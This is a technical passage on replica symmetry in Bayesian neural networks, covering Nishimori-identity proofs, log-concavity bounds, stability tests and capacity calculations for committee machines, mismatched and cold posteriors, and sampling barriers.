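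The identity is exact for a network of any size and depth, but it holds only on average over teachers and datasets, and only if the prior, the architecture and the noise model are all correct. In the one-weight model y = w + noise, suppose the noise has variance Δ but the student assumes Δ′. The average of w⁰w¹ is 1/(1 + Δ′), while the average of w¹w² is (1 + Δ)/(1 + Δ′)². These averages are equal only if Δ′ = Δ.

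The identity alone does not make the overlap concentrate. The network with two interchangeable neurons satisfies it, because the teacher's neurons are equally likely to be in either peak's order. We need another argument to show that the overlap has only one typical value.

### How a little extra information fixes the overlap

The standard proof gives the student a very noisy direct observation of each of the teacher's weights,

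√λ wᵢ⁰ + zᵢ,

where zᵢ is standard Gaussian noise and λ is small. The student is told λ, so the model is still matched and the Nishimori identity still applies. For weights of unit variance, each observation carries at most λ/2 nats of information. If λ goes to zero as d grows, the free energy per weight has the same limit as before.

If λ shrinks more slowly than 1/d, the observations together can still distinguish between peaks. Suppose that the network with two interchangeable neurons has d = 10,000 and λ = 0.001, and that the data have already determined the weights up to the order of the neurons. The extra observations favour the correct order by 20 nats on average, or odds of about 500 million to one, although they add at most 0.0005 nats per weight. Barbier and Panchenko compare such perturbations to the weak external field that physicists apply to a magnet so that it settles into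 one of two opposite directions.

The extra observations also limit fluctuations that have nothing to do with a known symmetry. Let M(λ) be the mean squared error per weight of the posterior mean. In the matched setting,

−dM/dλ = (1/d) Σᵢⱼ E[(⟨wᵢwⱼ⟩ − ⟨wᵢ⟩⟨wⱼ⟩)²].

Correlations make the error M fall faster, because observing one weight also gives information about the others. But M starts at 1 or less and cannot become negative, so it cannot fall quickly for long. Over an interval of λ with length ε, the mean squared covariance between two weights averages at most 1/(dε). For d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01 this is 0.0001, so the typical covariance is at most about 0.01. Stronger correlations could exist at special values of λ, but not throughout the interval.

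Barbier uses a bound of this kind to show that the variance of the overlap for one dataset, averaged over λ, is at most of order 1/√(dε). Bounding the variation between datasets also requires the free energy to be self-averaging, meaning that almost all datasets have nearly the same free energy at each λ. The average overlap is, up to a factor, the slope of the free energy as a function of λ. If two nearly convex curves lie close together, their slopes must also be close at most points, so almost all datasets have nearly the same average overlap too. The resulting bound on the total variance is of order (ε⁴d)^(−1/6), which vanishes only if ε shrinks more slowly than d^(−1/4).

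These theorems establish replica symmetry for a slightly perturbed model. This is enough for the free energy, because the perturbation does not change its limit. In the original model, the overlap may still have several values, as with the two interchangeable neurons.

### Which networks the theorems cover

Barbier's theorem applies to a matched student with bounded weights and a fixed number k of hidden neurons, whose overlaps form a k × k matrix. For a single dataset, these conditions are enough, even if the weights are not independent. To control the variation between datasets, the theorem also assumes that the variance of the free energy per input component is at most of order 1/d. Its examples include committee machines with a few neurons.

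The theorem of Barbier and Panchenko has a stronger conclusion but needs stronger assumptions. The weights must also be independent under the prior, and relabelling individual weights must not change the statistics of the posterior. Then, as d grows, overlaps between any number of replicas, such as (1/d) Σᵢ wᵢ¹wᵢ²wᵢ³, concentrate, and any fixed number of weights become independent. The theorem assumes bounded weights, so strictly speaking Gaussian weights need an additional truncation argument.

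Neither theorem covers a network whose width grows with d. In Barbier's proof, the extra observations can change the free energy per input component by up to (2k + 1)k²ε if no weight exceeds 1. With d = 200 and k = 100, even ε = 1/d allows a change of about 10,000, or 100 per weight, while the free energy per weight is of order one. The symmetry that Barbier and Panchenko assume also fails, because in a hidden layer one can relabel whole neurons or whole input components but not individual weights.

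The simplest version of the theorem, for one scalar overlap, should still apply to the overlap averaged over all kd weights if the weights are bounded and the perturbed free energy concentrates. But this average doesn't determine each neuron's overlap or the quadratic overlap R₂, which the quadratic-data formula requires.

In that regime the weights may not become independent either. The formula contains a matrix integral, which Barbier and colleagues take as a sign that the posterior does not separate into independent weights in the usual way. Each pair of weights may be only weakly correlated, but there are so many pairs that the correlations together affect the free energy. Barbier and colleagues suggest this is why some matrix denoising algorithms that assume independence do not converge properly. The overlaps may still concentrate, and they rely on the matched setting to justify this.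 The justification is strong because the Nishimori identity holds at any width, but it is not a proof.

### A posterior with a single peak

A probability density is log-concave if its logarithm is a concave function. For a linear neuron with a standard Gaussian prior and Gaussian label noise,

−ln P(w | D) = ½|w|² + (1/2Δ) Σₘ (yₘ − w·xₘ/√d)² + constant.

This function is strongly convex, with curvature at least 1 in every direction for any inputs and labels. It has only one minimum, so replicas cannot settle around different minima.

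The Brascamp–Lieb inequality makes this quantitative. If the curvature is at least c in every direction, the posterior variance of any smooth function g is at most ⟨|∇g|²⟩/c. The overlap Q¹² is a function of the 2d weights of two replicas, and its squared gradient is (|w¹|² + |w²|²)/d². The variance of the overlap for one dataset is therefore at most 2T/(cd), where T is the posterior mean square of a weight. In the matched regression example both c and T are about 1, so for d = 1,000 the standard deviation is at most about 0.045, and the actual value was 0.021.

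This argument does not involve the teacher, so it holds even if the student's assumptions are wrong. Suppose n = 2d and the true noise variance is 0.5, but the student assumes 0.01. The average teacher–student overlap is then 0.990, while the average student–student overlap is 1.46, because the student has fitted much of the noise with larger weights. The Nishimori identity fails, but each overlap still has a narrow distribution. The replica-symmetric calculation remains correct as long as it treats the two overlaps as separate order parameters.

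In *Strong replica symmetry for high-dimensional disordered log-concave Gibbs measures*, Barbier, Panchenko and Sáenz (2020) prove a general theorem of this kind for bounded weights. If the posterior is log-concave but has flat directions, they add a small penalty ε|w|²/2, where ε goes to zero more slowly than 1/d. The variance of the overlap for one dataset is then at most 2/(dε). To control the variation between datasets, they assume that the weights are interchangeable and that ln Z fluctuates by much less than d, even after a small fixed change to the energy. Under these conditions, overlaps between any number of replicas concentrate, as in the matched theorem. They mention linear regression with a mismatched student as one likely application.

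The same argument applies in the kernel limit, where the network is a Bayesian linear regression on the kernel's eigenfunctions, with eigenvalues ηⱼ. The output is linear in the weights wⱼ, which have standard Gaussian priors, so with Gaussian noise the curvature is again at least 1. The relevant overlap is now Σⱼ ηⱼwⱼ¹wⱼ², and its variance is at most 2 Σⱼ ηⱼ²⟨wⱼ²⟩, where ⟨·⟩ is the posterior mean. This bound is small if the kernel's variance is spread over many eigenvalues. Real labels and a wrong noise level therefore do not break replica symmetry here, and neither does classification with a logistic likelihood, because its logarithm is also concave.

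The posterior over the original weights is not log-concave, even in this limit. With a single linear neuron, f = vwx, changing the sign of both v and w leaves the output unchanged, so the posterior has at least two peaks. The kernel description avoids this problem by working with the network's outputs instead of its weights. But when k is comparable to n, the kernel varies with the inner weights, and the log-concavity argument no longer applies. A network in the proportional regime that learns real labels therefore has neither guarantee.

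The posterior of a single neuron can also fail to be log-concave. This can happen when the weights are restricted to +1 and −1, which do not form a convex set, or when the likelihood is Cauchy, because its logarithm curves upward for large errors.

### Proving the formula by interpolation

Once we know the overlap concentrates, we can derive the free energy without replicas. Barbier and colleagues do this in their proof for generalised linear models, which are single neurons with an arbitrary output rule. They connect the learning problem to a much simpler one through a parameter t between 0 and 1.

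- At t = 0 the student receives the original dataset.
- At t = 1 it receives a direct noisy observation of each weight, √r wᵢ⁰ + zᵢ. It also receives n labels, each of which depends on its own separate unknown number. This problem splits into independent one-variable problems, so its free entropy per weight is ψ(r) + α₁Ψ(q), the first two terms of the replica formula.
- In between, the student receives a mixture. The original signal w⁰·x/√d shrinks by a factor of √(1 − t), while the substitutes for it become stronger at rates r(t) and q(t).

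The derivative of the free entropy with respect to t has a simple part, which produces the remaining term −qr/2, and a remainder proportional to

E⟨(A − r(t))(Q⁰¹ − q(t))⟩,

where A is an average over the examples. The proof removes the remainder by choosing q(t) to be the average overlap at each t. That average depends on the path, so this choice amounts to solving a differential equation. Because the overlap concentrates, Q⁰¹ − q(t) is then close to zero for nearly every sample and dataset. What remains is

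E[ln Z]/d ≈ ψ(∫r dt) + α₁Ψ(∫q dt) − ½ ∫ r(t)q(t) dt.

Two choices of r(t) give matching bounds on the free entropy. With a constant r, the right-hand side is at least the minimum of the replica formula over q. This holds for every r, so the free entropy is at least the largest of these minima. Choosing r(t) = 2α₁Ψ′(q(t)) and using the convexity of ψ and Ψ gives the same value as an upper bound. A separate argument shows that this value is the replica result, which completes the proof. The method is called adaptive interpolation because the path depends on the overlap.

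For the theorem to apply, the components of the inputs must be independent with mean zero, unit variance and a bounded third moment, but they need not be Gaussian. The prior must have a finite third moment, and the output rule must be continuous almost everywhere, with a finite moment of order slightly above two. The labels must either contain some Gaussian noise or be whole numbers. Barbier and colleagues use the Nishimori identity to simplify the derivative and to show that the overlap concentrates, and they state that the formula does not hold outside the matched setting. The bound on the variance of the overlap shrinks only like d^(−1/8), which is 0.1 for d = 100 million, so the theorem gives the correct limit but no useful guarantee for a network of ordinary size.

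### What is proved for wide networks

The formulas are much better established in some limits than in others. Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024) report in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* that mathematicians have confirmed the replica results for a fixed number of hidden neurons. Their own solution of the purely quadratic network combines the proved formula for a single neuron with results on matrix denoising, and they call it a claim rather than a theorem.

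The result agrees with a simple count of unknowns. Without label noise, their formula predicts perfect generalization above α₂ = γ − γ²/2 when the hidden layer is no wider than the input. For d = 200 and k = 100, this threshold is 15,000 examples. The teacher has 20,000 weights, but 4,950 rotation angles don't affect the labels, which leaves 15,050 unknowns. Barbier and colleagues cite a separate rigorous result for this network.

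| Setting (matched unless stated) | Status of the replica-symmetric formula |
|---|---|
| One neuron, n like d | Proved for a large class of priors and output rules |
| Fixed number of hidden neurons, n like d | Proved |
| Kernel limit, any labels | Replica symmetry follows from log-concavity, but the formula also assumes Gaussian errors |
| Proportional regime, odd and smooth activation | Proved, for any fixed number of layers |
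| Proportional regime, sign or ReLU activation | Replica calculation, supported by simulations |
| Quadratic-data regime, quadratic activation, Gaussian weights | Proved |
| Quadratic-data regime, one hidden layer, μ₂ = 0 | Conjectured to be exact, with a partial proof and good numerical agreement |
| Quadratic-data regime, one hidden layer, other activations with μ₂ ≠ 0, such as ReLU | Good numerical agreement, but exactness is open |
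| Quadratic-data regime, three or more hidden layers, μ₀ = μ₁ = μ₂ = 0 | Conjectured to be exact, tested mostly in small networks |

In the matched cases that remain unproved, replica symmetry is probably the safest of the assumptions. The Nishimori identity does not guarantee the others, such as jointly Gaussian outputs.

### Replica symmetry allows sudden transitions

Replica symmetry concerns the spread of the overlap at a given amount of data. The free entropy of a replica-symmetric model can still have several local maxima as a function of the overlap. The highest one may change as the amount of data grows, which makes the solution jump.

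A neuron that Barbier and colleagues call the symmetric door has a particularly simple transition. Its d weights are +1 or −1, and its noiseless label indicates whether |w·x/√d| exceeds a threshold. Both labels are equally likely when the threshold is 0.674. A typical weight vector, unrelated to the teacher, then fits each label with probability ½, so such vectors contribute 2⁻ⁿ to Z, or −n ln 2 to ln Z. The teacher's weights and their negatives fit every label, but they are only two of the 2ᵈ possible vectors, so they contribute about −d ln 2. The two contributions are equal at n = d, where the student goes from having learned nothing to being able to predict perfectly.

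The absolute value of the overlap therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at α₁ = 1. On either side of the jump it has a single typical value, as replica symmetry requires. Both values can occur with appreciable probability only at the transition, which the theorem on the overlap excludes because the maximum is not unique there. A worse solution of the same equations exists up to about α₁ = 1.566. For a perceptron with binary weights, the jump to perfect generalization is at 1.249 and the worse solution exists up to 1.493.

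Physicists had earlier argued that metastable states of the binary perceptron exist up to at least 1.628. This does not contradict the proved formula, because these states make up a vanishing share of the posterior. Replica symmetry describes the samples that dominate the posterior, but the states in which an algorithm gets stuck may have a more complicated structure.

### A replica-symmetric formula can still be wrong

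When a replica-symmetric prediction disagrees with an experiment, replica symmetry breaking is only one possible explanation. In the one-dimensional example of Tomasini and colleagues, the kernel posterior has only one peak, yet the predicted learning curve is wrong because the Gaussian assumption fails.

The proportional-regime formula fails for a different reason when n grows like d², although the Nishimori identity still holds in a matched network. The formula has the wrong covariance between replicas because it omits the contributions of the quadratic term and of aligned neurons. Some researchers had attributed the failure to non-Gaussian outputs, but the experiments of Barbier and colleagues suggest otherwise.

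Posterior samples can help distinguish these cases. If the distribution of overlaps between independent, well-equilibrated samples is narrow and becomes narrower as the network grows, replica symmetry is probably not the problem. It then makes more sense to check the Gaussian assumption and the choice of order parameters.

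## When does replica symmetry fail, and by how much?

Replica symmetry fails most clearly when a network has to fit labels that no teacher generated. For a wide committee machine with ReLU activation and random labels, the replica-symmetric formula overestimates by about 11% the number of examples the network can fit. With sign activation, the overestimate grows without limit as the network gets wider. A Bayesian network with a wrong prior or noise model lies between these cases and the matched setting, and for most such networks nobody has checked whether replica symmetry holds.

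### A negative entropy

The problem first appeared in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick spin glass, which has spins with values +1 or −1 and random couplings between all pairs. At zero temperature, the replica-symmetric solution has an entropy of −0.16 per spin, which is impossible because the entropy here is the logarithm of a number of configurations. *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks* (2025) traces the negative value to treating all replicas identically. The predicted minimum energy, −0.798 per spin, is also wrong, but only by about 4.5%.

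In 1979 Giorgio Parisi solved the problem by letting the overlap vary between pairs of replicas in a specific pattern. One step of his scheme raises the entropy to −0.01 and the energy to −0.765. With infinitely many steps, the entropy is zero and the energy is −0.763.

The same check works for a perceptron with weights of +1 or −1. With random labels, replica symmetry predicts that solutions exist up to 1.27 examples per weight. But there are only 2ᵈ weight vectors, and each fits n random labels with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so almost no dataset with more than one example per weight has a solution. The replica-symmetric entropy becomes negative at 0.83 examples per weight, which is the accepted capacity. With continuous weights, ln Z is the logarithm of a volume and can be negative even when the calculation is correct, so errors are harder to spot.

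### One step of breaking, and many

Parisi's simplest pattern divides the s replicas into groups of m. Two replicas in the same group have overlap q₁, and two in different groups have a smaller overlap q₀. Each replica can be paired with s − 1 others, of which s − m are in different groups. As s goes to 0, the fraction (s − m)/(s − 1) tends to m. The group size m, originally a whole number, therefore becomes the probability that two posterior samples for the same dataset have overlap q₀. If m is 0.3, 30% of pairs have overlap q₀ and 70% have overlap q₁.

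This pattern, called one-step replica symmetry breaking, describes a posterior that has split into separate clusters of weights, with overlap q₁ inside a cluster and q₀ between clusters. The free entropy must then be stationary in q₀, q₁ and m. *Deep Neural Nets as Hamiltonians* notes that a calculation that allows breaking often gives q₀ = q₁, in which case the solution is replica symmetric.

One can divide each group into smaller groups and repeat this as often as necessary. In the limit, called full replica symmetry breaking, the order parameter is a function q(x) that increases as x goes from 0 to 1. Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi (2025) explain in *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks* that the inverse function x(q) is the probability that two samples have an overlap below q, so its slope is the probability density of the overlap. A constant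 q(x) is replica symmetric, a single step is one-step breaking, and a continuous rise means that the overlap has a continuous range of values. The clusters then form a family tree. Among any three samples, the two smallest overlaps are equal, just as two siblings are equally distant from their cousin. Physicists call this ultrametricity.

The replica-symmetric free energy can be correct even when the posterior splits into clusters. If there are exponentially many clusters of similar size, two samples almost never fall into the same one, so m is 1 and nearly every pair has overlap q₀. The binary perceptron with random labels is an extreme example. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* describes its structure as frozen, meaning that a typical cluster is a single solution. The replica-symmetric calculation still gives the correct number of solutions up to the capacity.

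### Testing whether the symmetric solution is stable

In 1978 Jairo de Almeida and David Thouless asked what happens if the overlaps between different pairs of replicas differ slightly. A replica-symmetric solution is stable if such differences lower the probability of the configuration and die out. If they grow instead, the solution is unstable and the true solution must break the symmetry.

For a single neuron with a Gaussian prior on its weights, the test requires one number:

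Λ = α₁(1 − q)² E[ℓ″(h)²],

where α₁ is the number of examples per weight and h is the neuron's average output on one example, before the student learns that example's label. ℓ(h) is the log-probability that the student then gives to the label, and its second derivative measures how tightly the label constrains the output. The replica-symmetric solution is stable if Λ is less than 1.

In linear regression, ℓ″ is −1/(Δ + 1 − q). With α₁ = 2 and Δ = 0.5, q is 0.719 and Λ is 0.259. Λ also determines how strongly the weights are correlated under the posterior. The sum of all squared covariances, divided by d, is (1 − q)²/(1 − Λ), or 0.106 here, compared with 0.079 for independent weights with the same variance. As Λ approaches 1, the sum diverges and the variance of the overlap no longer shrinks like 1/d.

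For linear regression, Λ does not depend on the labels, so a wrong noise model affects stability only through the noise variance the student assumes. If the student assumes 0.01 when the true variance is 0.5, Λ rises to 0.490, still below the stability limit of 1. Λ can reach 1 only if the student assumes noiseless labels and n = d, where double descent peaks.

The test covers only small deviations from symmetry, so it can miss a solution with very different overlaps that becomes dominant while the symmetric solution is still stable. The clearest examples are perceptrons with binary weights and perceptrons with the negative margins discussed below.

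### A wide network with random labels

Annesi and colleagues studied a tree committee machine, a network with one hidden layer in which each of the k neurons receives its own d/k components of the input. The network has d inner weights, so α₁ = n/d is the number of examples per weight. The readout weights are fixed, and each neuron's inner weight vector has a fixed norm. The inputs are Gaussian, and each label is +1 or −1 at random. Z is the fraction of weight space that classifies every example correctly. In Bayesian terms, the student has a uniform prior and a likelihood for noiseless labels from a teacher, although there is no teacher.

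The calculation takes d and n to infinity first and k afterwards, so the hidden layer is very wide but still much narrower than the input. By the central limit theorem, the outputs of different replicas on the same input are then jointly Gaussian. If two replicas have overlap q, the average product of their activations is

K(q) = E[σ(u)σ(u′)],

where u and u′ are standard Gaussian variables with covariance q. This is the kernel of the infinitely wide network with a different argument. In the kernel limit, q would measure the similarity of two inputs to the same random network. Here it measures the similarity of two trained networks that receive the same input. The free entropy has the same form as for a perceptron, with K(q) in place of q in the energetic part.

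Under replica symmetry, the network can fit random labels up to

α₁ = 2K′(1)/(K(1) − K(0)).

A linear activation has K(q) = q, which gives Gardner's capacity of 2. For ReLU, K(1) and K′(1) are both ½ and K(0) is 1/(2π), so the capacity is 2π/(π − 1) ≈ 2.934.

The stability number now has an extra term, which comes from the curvature of the kernel:

Λ = qK″(q)/K′(q) + α₁(1 − q)²K′(q)² E[ℓ″(h)²].

For ReLU, the sum of the two terms reaches 1 at 1.721 examples per weight. Solving the equations numerically gives an overlap of about 0.72 at that point, where the curvature term contributes 0.44 and the other term 0.56.

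The formula also shows that, for every nonlinear activation, the replica-symmetric solution becomes unstable before α₁ reaches the capacity it predicts. As α₁ approaches this capacity, q tends to 1 and the second term tends to α₁/2. The predicted capacity is greater than 2 for every nonlinear activation, so this term alone exceeds 1.

Annesi and colleagues solved the equations with 100 steps of replica symmetry breaking. To locate the capacity, they required the network's output to have the correct sign and exceed a small margin. The derivative of ln Z with respect to the margin diverges at capacity, so its inverse falls to zero there, and they fitted a straight line to the inverse to find that point. The linear decrease has not yet been proved, but their numerical solutions followed it closely.

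| | ReLU | tanh | erf | Swish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replica symmetry becomes unstable | 1.721 | 1.753 | 1.720 | 1.806 |
| Capacity, replica symmetric | 2.934 | 2.356 | 2.451 | 2.424 |
| Capacity, one step of breaking | 2.664 | 2.306 | 2.375 | 2.386 |
| Capacity, full breaking | 2.650 | 2.305 | 2.373 | 2.384 |
| Excess of the replica-symmetric value | 10.7% | 2.2% | 3.3% | 1.7% |

All the thresholds are in examples per weight. Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. A single step of replica symmetry breaking removes nearly all of the error, leaving an excess of 0.5% for ReLU and less than 0.1% for the others.

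The error in the free energy is zero up to the instability and stays small just above it, because q(x) moves away from a constant continuously. The error becomes very large near capacity. At 2.8 examples per weight, the replica-symmetric formula for ReLU gives a finite ln Z per weight, although almost every dataset of that size has Z = 0.

The activation also matters in a different problem. *Deep Neural Nets as Hamiltonians* fixes the weights at random values and treats the network's output as the energy of its input. A network with one hidden layer and a sine activation then breaks replica symmetry, while shallow tanh and ReLU networks seem not to.

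### Sign activations and capacities that grow with width

For the sign activation, K′(1) is infinite, so the replica-symmetric capacity grows without limit as the network gets wider. We can find how fast it grows from its reciprocal, which is the average squared size of the smallest change in the hidden neurons' inputs that would correct a random example, counting zero for examples already correct. In a perceptron, half the examples are wrong and the average is ½, which gives a capacity of 2.

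In a sign committee, the votes for and against the correct label typically differ by about √k, so correcting an example means flipping about √k neurons. Among the k neurons, about that many have inputs within about 1/√k of zero, so flipping them takes a total squared change of only about 1/√k. Working out the constant gives a capacity of √(72k/π), or about 4.8√k examples per weight.

This cannot be right, because Graeme Mitchison and Richard Durbin proved in 1989 that the capacity per weight grows no faster than ln k. In 1992 Eli Barkai, David Hansel and Haim Sompolinsky pointed out the contradiction and attributed it to replica symmetry breaking. They studied tree and fully connected committee machines, and found that the symmetric solution of the tree becomes unstable at a number of examples per weight that stays finite as k grows.

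With one step of replica symmetry breaking, the capacity grows like (16/π)√(ln k), where k is the number of neurons. For 100 neurons this is about 11 examples per weight, compared with 48 under replica symmetry. For 10,000 neurons the two values are 15 and 479. Both formulas are for large k, but the two capacities also differ considerably in small networks. For a committee of three neurons, *Replica Symmetry Breaking and the Kuhn-Tucker Cavity Method* quotes a capacity of 4.02 under replica symmetry and about 3.0 with breaking.

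In *Weight Space Structure and Internal Representations*, Monasson and Zecchina explain where the clusters come from. They group the weights by internal representation, the list of outputs that every hidden neuron produces on every training example. For a given list, finding each neuron's weights is a perceptron problem, so the weights that produce the list form a convex region. The full set of solutions is a union of a huge number of these regions, and replica symmetry breaking reflects how the total volume is divided among them. In *Learning and Generalization Theories of Large Committee–Machines*, they derive the (16/π)√(ln k) law from these volumes and note that it agrees with the one-step result. The agreement is useful evidence, although their method also relies on analytic continuation, which it uses twice.

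A replica-symmetric capacity can satisfy a rigorous upper bound and still be too high. *Multilayer neural networks with extensively many hidden units* analyzes a network whose hidden units compute Boolean functions of a few inputs each. With three inputs per unit, the capacity cannot exceed 2.394. The replica-symmetric value is below this bound, but the paper describes it as very likely an overestimate.

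The capacity can also be more sensitive to replica symmetry breaking than some other quantities. *Correlations between hidden units in multilayer neural networks and replica symmetry breaking* (Malzahn and Engel, 1999) examined three types of network with three hidden units at capacity. Breaking markedly changed the capacity and the distribution of inputs to the hidden units, but hardly affected the correlations between the units' outputs.

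### Deep networks with random labels

Yoshino (2019), in *From complex to simple*, extended the calculation to deep networks with sign activations. Every layer, including the input and output, has d neurons, and the network must map n random inputs to n random outputs. Yoshino treats the hidden neurons' outputs as unknowns alongside the weights, so each layer interacts only with its neighbours, and the overlaps can differ from layer to layer.

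With few examples, all overlaps between different replicas are zero and replica symmetry holds. At n/d ≈ 2.03, it breaks in the layers next to the input and output, where the overlaps take a continuous range of values. It breaks in the next layers in from each end at n/d ≈ 15.9. In deeper layers the threshold nearly triples with each layer, so the centre of a deep network remains replica symmetric even for large datasets. The outermost layers have the most complicated tree of clusters, and the tree loses about one level with each layer towards the centre.

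Replica symmetry breaks even though the network has far more weights than outputs to fit. In a network with ten layers of weights, n/d = 2.03 corresponds to only 0.2 output bits per weight.

The calculation ignores closed loops of interactions between neurons in neighbouring layers. Yoshino describes this approximation as uncontrolled for fully connected layers in *Spatially heterogeneous learning by a deep student machine* (2023). The approximation becomes exact if each neuron receives c inputs chosen at random from the previous layer, where c is large but much smaller than the width, because loops are then rare. It also makes the input and output ends behave identically, which they would not do in a real network. The result is therefore solid evidence for replica symmetry breaking in sparsely connected networks, but only suggestive for fully connected ones. If a teacher with the same architecture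 supplies the outputs instead, the setting is matched and Yoshino uses a replica-symmetric solution.

### Wrong assumptions without replica symmetry breaking

Practitioners usually choose a Bayesian neural network's prior for convenience, and their noise model is at best a guess. When the prior and noise model don't match the process that generated the data, replica symmetry is no longer guaranteed, but it may still hold.

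*Phase Transitions in Mismatched Bayesian Inference for the Ising Model* (2026) describes an extreme effect of wrong assumptions in a model of magnetic spins, not a neural network. In what it calls the overconfident phase, posterior samples agree with one another but have no overlap with the truth. The paper found no such phase in two dimensions. As in mismatched linear regression, the samples' disagreement with the truth does not by itself break replica symmetry.

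The log-concavity argument for linear regression and the kernel limit also applies to the tempered posteriors that some practitioners use to improve predictions. Tempering raises the likelihood to a power 1/T, and a "cold" posterior also raises the prior to that power, with T below 1. For Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the cold posterior is exactly an ordinary posterior with noise variance TΔ and prior variance T. For binary labels with an assumed flip probability p, tempering changes the odds of a flip from p/(1 − p) to (p/(1 − p))^(1/T). At T = ¼, an assumed flip probability of 10% becomes about one in 6,600.

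### Where cooling or non-convexity breaks the symmetry

In a network with a nonlinear hidden layer, cooling the posterior can break replica symmetry. The stability condition of Annesi and colleagues also applies to a student that tolerates errors. We solved this condition numerically for the ReLU committee with random labels and an assumed flip probability of 10%, and found that the ordinary posterior becomes unstable at about 6.5 examples per weight. As the temperature T goes to zero, the threshold falls to 1.72. At three examples per weight, the ordinary posterior therefore passes the stability test, but a sufficiently cold one does not. Random labels are the most extreme form of label noise, and a smaller fraction of wrong labels may have a weaker effect.

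Raising the posterior's temperature does not guarantee replica symmetry, because the outcome also depends on how temperature enters the likelihood. For binary perceptrons with random labels, *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* finds that with one choice of likelihood the posterior stays glassy, with its samples divided among clusters, at every finite temperature. With another choice, which Heinz Horner studied earlier, the frozen structure disappears above a certain temperature.

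A non-convex problem can break replica symmetry even for a single neuron with continuous weights. In one example from Annesi and colleagues, the weights have a fixed norm and the neuron may get each label wrong by up to a set amount (a negative margin). If this tolerance is small, full breaking occurs once there are enough examples. If it is larger, one-step breaking occurs first, and if it is very large, the posterior splits into exponentially many clusters before the symmetric solution becomes unstable. These results depend on the prior as well as the likelihood. Each constraint allows a convex set of weights, so a Gaussian prior would give a log-concave posterior, but fixing the norm restricts the weights to a sphere, which is not convex.

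Pastore (2021), in *Critical properties of the SAT/UNSAT transitions in the classification problem of structured data*, changes the likelihood instead. The training data are pairs of similar inputs, and a neuron must give both members of a pair the same label. If the labels are specified, the problem is convex and replica symmetry holds up to the capacity, where the symmetry is only marginally stable. If the labels only have to agree, the allowed weights for each pair form two opposite regions. Replica symmetry breaks below the capacity for every degree of similarity within the pairs, and full replica symmetry breaking describes the solutions at capacity.

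### A teacher with the wrong temperature or prior

When a teacher generates the labels and the student has the wrong noise level or prior, replica symmetry breaking is possible, but the available calculations do not show it. Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, studied a fully connected ReLU network with 1 ≪ k ≪ d. The labels are noiseless, but the student samples at an inverse temperature β, as if they had noise variance 1/β. Under replica symmetry, specialisation begins at

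n/(kd) = 2π/β + (π − 2)/2

examples per weight. This is 1.83 for β = 5 and 0.57 as β goes to infinity. In the second case the student correctly assumes noiseless labels, so replica symmetry has the support of the matched setting. At finite β it doesn't. Afanah and Rosenow examine the curvature of the free energy, but only for changes that preserve replica symmetry, and they state that this is not the de Almeida–Thouless test.

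*Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* also allows the prior to be wrong. Its energy includes a penalty on squared weights of strength λ, so the prior variance is 1/(βλ) and lowering the temperature produces a cold posterior. One set of experiments uses β = 10,000 and λ = 0.01, which gives a prior variance of 0.01, while the teacher's weights have variance 1. The replica-symmetric equations then have a "memorization" solution, in which the neurons of different student samples align with each other but not with the teacher's. This solution dominates for intermediate amounts of data when the temperature is low and regularization is weak. Above the predicted specialisation transition, simulations that start from random weights do not reach the predicted state. The paper suggests that explaining this may require replica symmetry breaking,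 but slow sampling could produce the same discrepancy even if the replica-symmetric free energy were exact.

These two studies disagree about ReLU networks at low temperature. Afanah and Rosenow find that the student–teacher overlap grows continuously from zero at every temperature, while the other study finds a jump at low temperature. A likely reason is that Afanah and Rosenow fix the norm of the weights, whereas in the other study a colder posterior also has a narrower prior. Replica symmetry breaking is probably not the reason, since both calculations assume replica symmetry.

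Replica symmetry may fail even in the matched setting. *Evidence of Replica Symmetry Breaking under the Nishimori conditions in epidemic inference* (2025) studies how to find the first infected person in an epidemic when the prior and likelihood are known exactly. The replica-symmetric solution is unstable towards one-step breaking, which the paper tentatively attributes to correlations in the random part of the model. The evidence is a stability calculation, not a proof, and it is unclear how it fits with Barbier's theorem that, in a matched model, a little extra information removes the spread of overlaps for a given dataset. The networks in this report have independent examples, so the suspected cause is absent, but the result is a good reason to run the stability test even when the assumptions are correct.

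### What this means for networks as wide as their input

Most of the replica formulas were derived for Bayesian networks with a fully connected hidden layer, k proportional to d, and a single output. None of the calculations that show replica symmetry breaking covers these networks. The number of examples per weight roughly indicates the risk of breaking. With d = k = 1,000, a dataset of 2,000 examples, typical of the proportional regime, has 0.002 examples per weight. The ReLU committee becomes unstable only at 1.72, about 860 times as many. Replica symmetry breaks in Yoshino's networks with fewer constraints per weight than in that committee, but those networks have to match d outputs for every example instead of one. Replica symmetry is therefore plausible in the proportional regime, even for real labels, though it is unproved. The sudden drop in error that Baglioni and colleagues saw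 in deep ReLU networks might involve breaking, but a jump between two replica-symmetric states would explain it equally well.

The quadratic-data regime is riskier because it has about as many examples as weights. For d = 200 and k = 100, the committee's threshold would correspond to about 34,000 examples, well within the range of the experiments by Barbier and colleagues. Their student is matched, so the threshold does not undermine their results. For a student with a cold posterior or a badly wrong noise model, the replica-symmetric formula would need a separate stability test. That test would be harder than the one for committee machines because the order parameters include the quadratic overlap R₂, whose entropy depends on whole matrices.

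## Can training and sampling reach the state that the free energy describes?

The free energy describes equilibrium, the posterior that a sampler would draw from after unlimited time, but not how long a real sampler takes to get there. In the quadratic-data regime, where the number of examples n grows like d², this time can be very long. Networks that start from random weights often stall in a state where no student neuron aligns with a teacher neuron, even though aligned states dominate the posterior. The replica formula can often predict the error at which they stall, because its equations have more than one solution.

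### A second solution as a trap

This happens in the earlier example with the cubic activation He₃/√6 and equal readouts. At α₂ = 1, the free entropy has one maximum at an overlap of Q = 0 and another at Q = 0.97 that is higher by 0.252 per example. For d = 200 there are 40,000 examples, so the aligned state has about e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times the posterior probability of the unaligned one.

A sampler that starts from random weights begins near Q = 0, and the free entropy falls before it rises as Q increases. Its minimum is at Q = 0.24, 0.0023 per example below its value at Q = 0, or about 90 for the whole dataset. If all the neurons had to align together, the sampler would have to pass through states roughly e⁹⁰ times less probable than the ones it starts from. This estimate is rough because the derivation justifies the formula only at its stationary points. The real barrier is probably lower, since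 neurons may align one at a time and each has only d weights.

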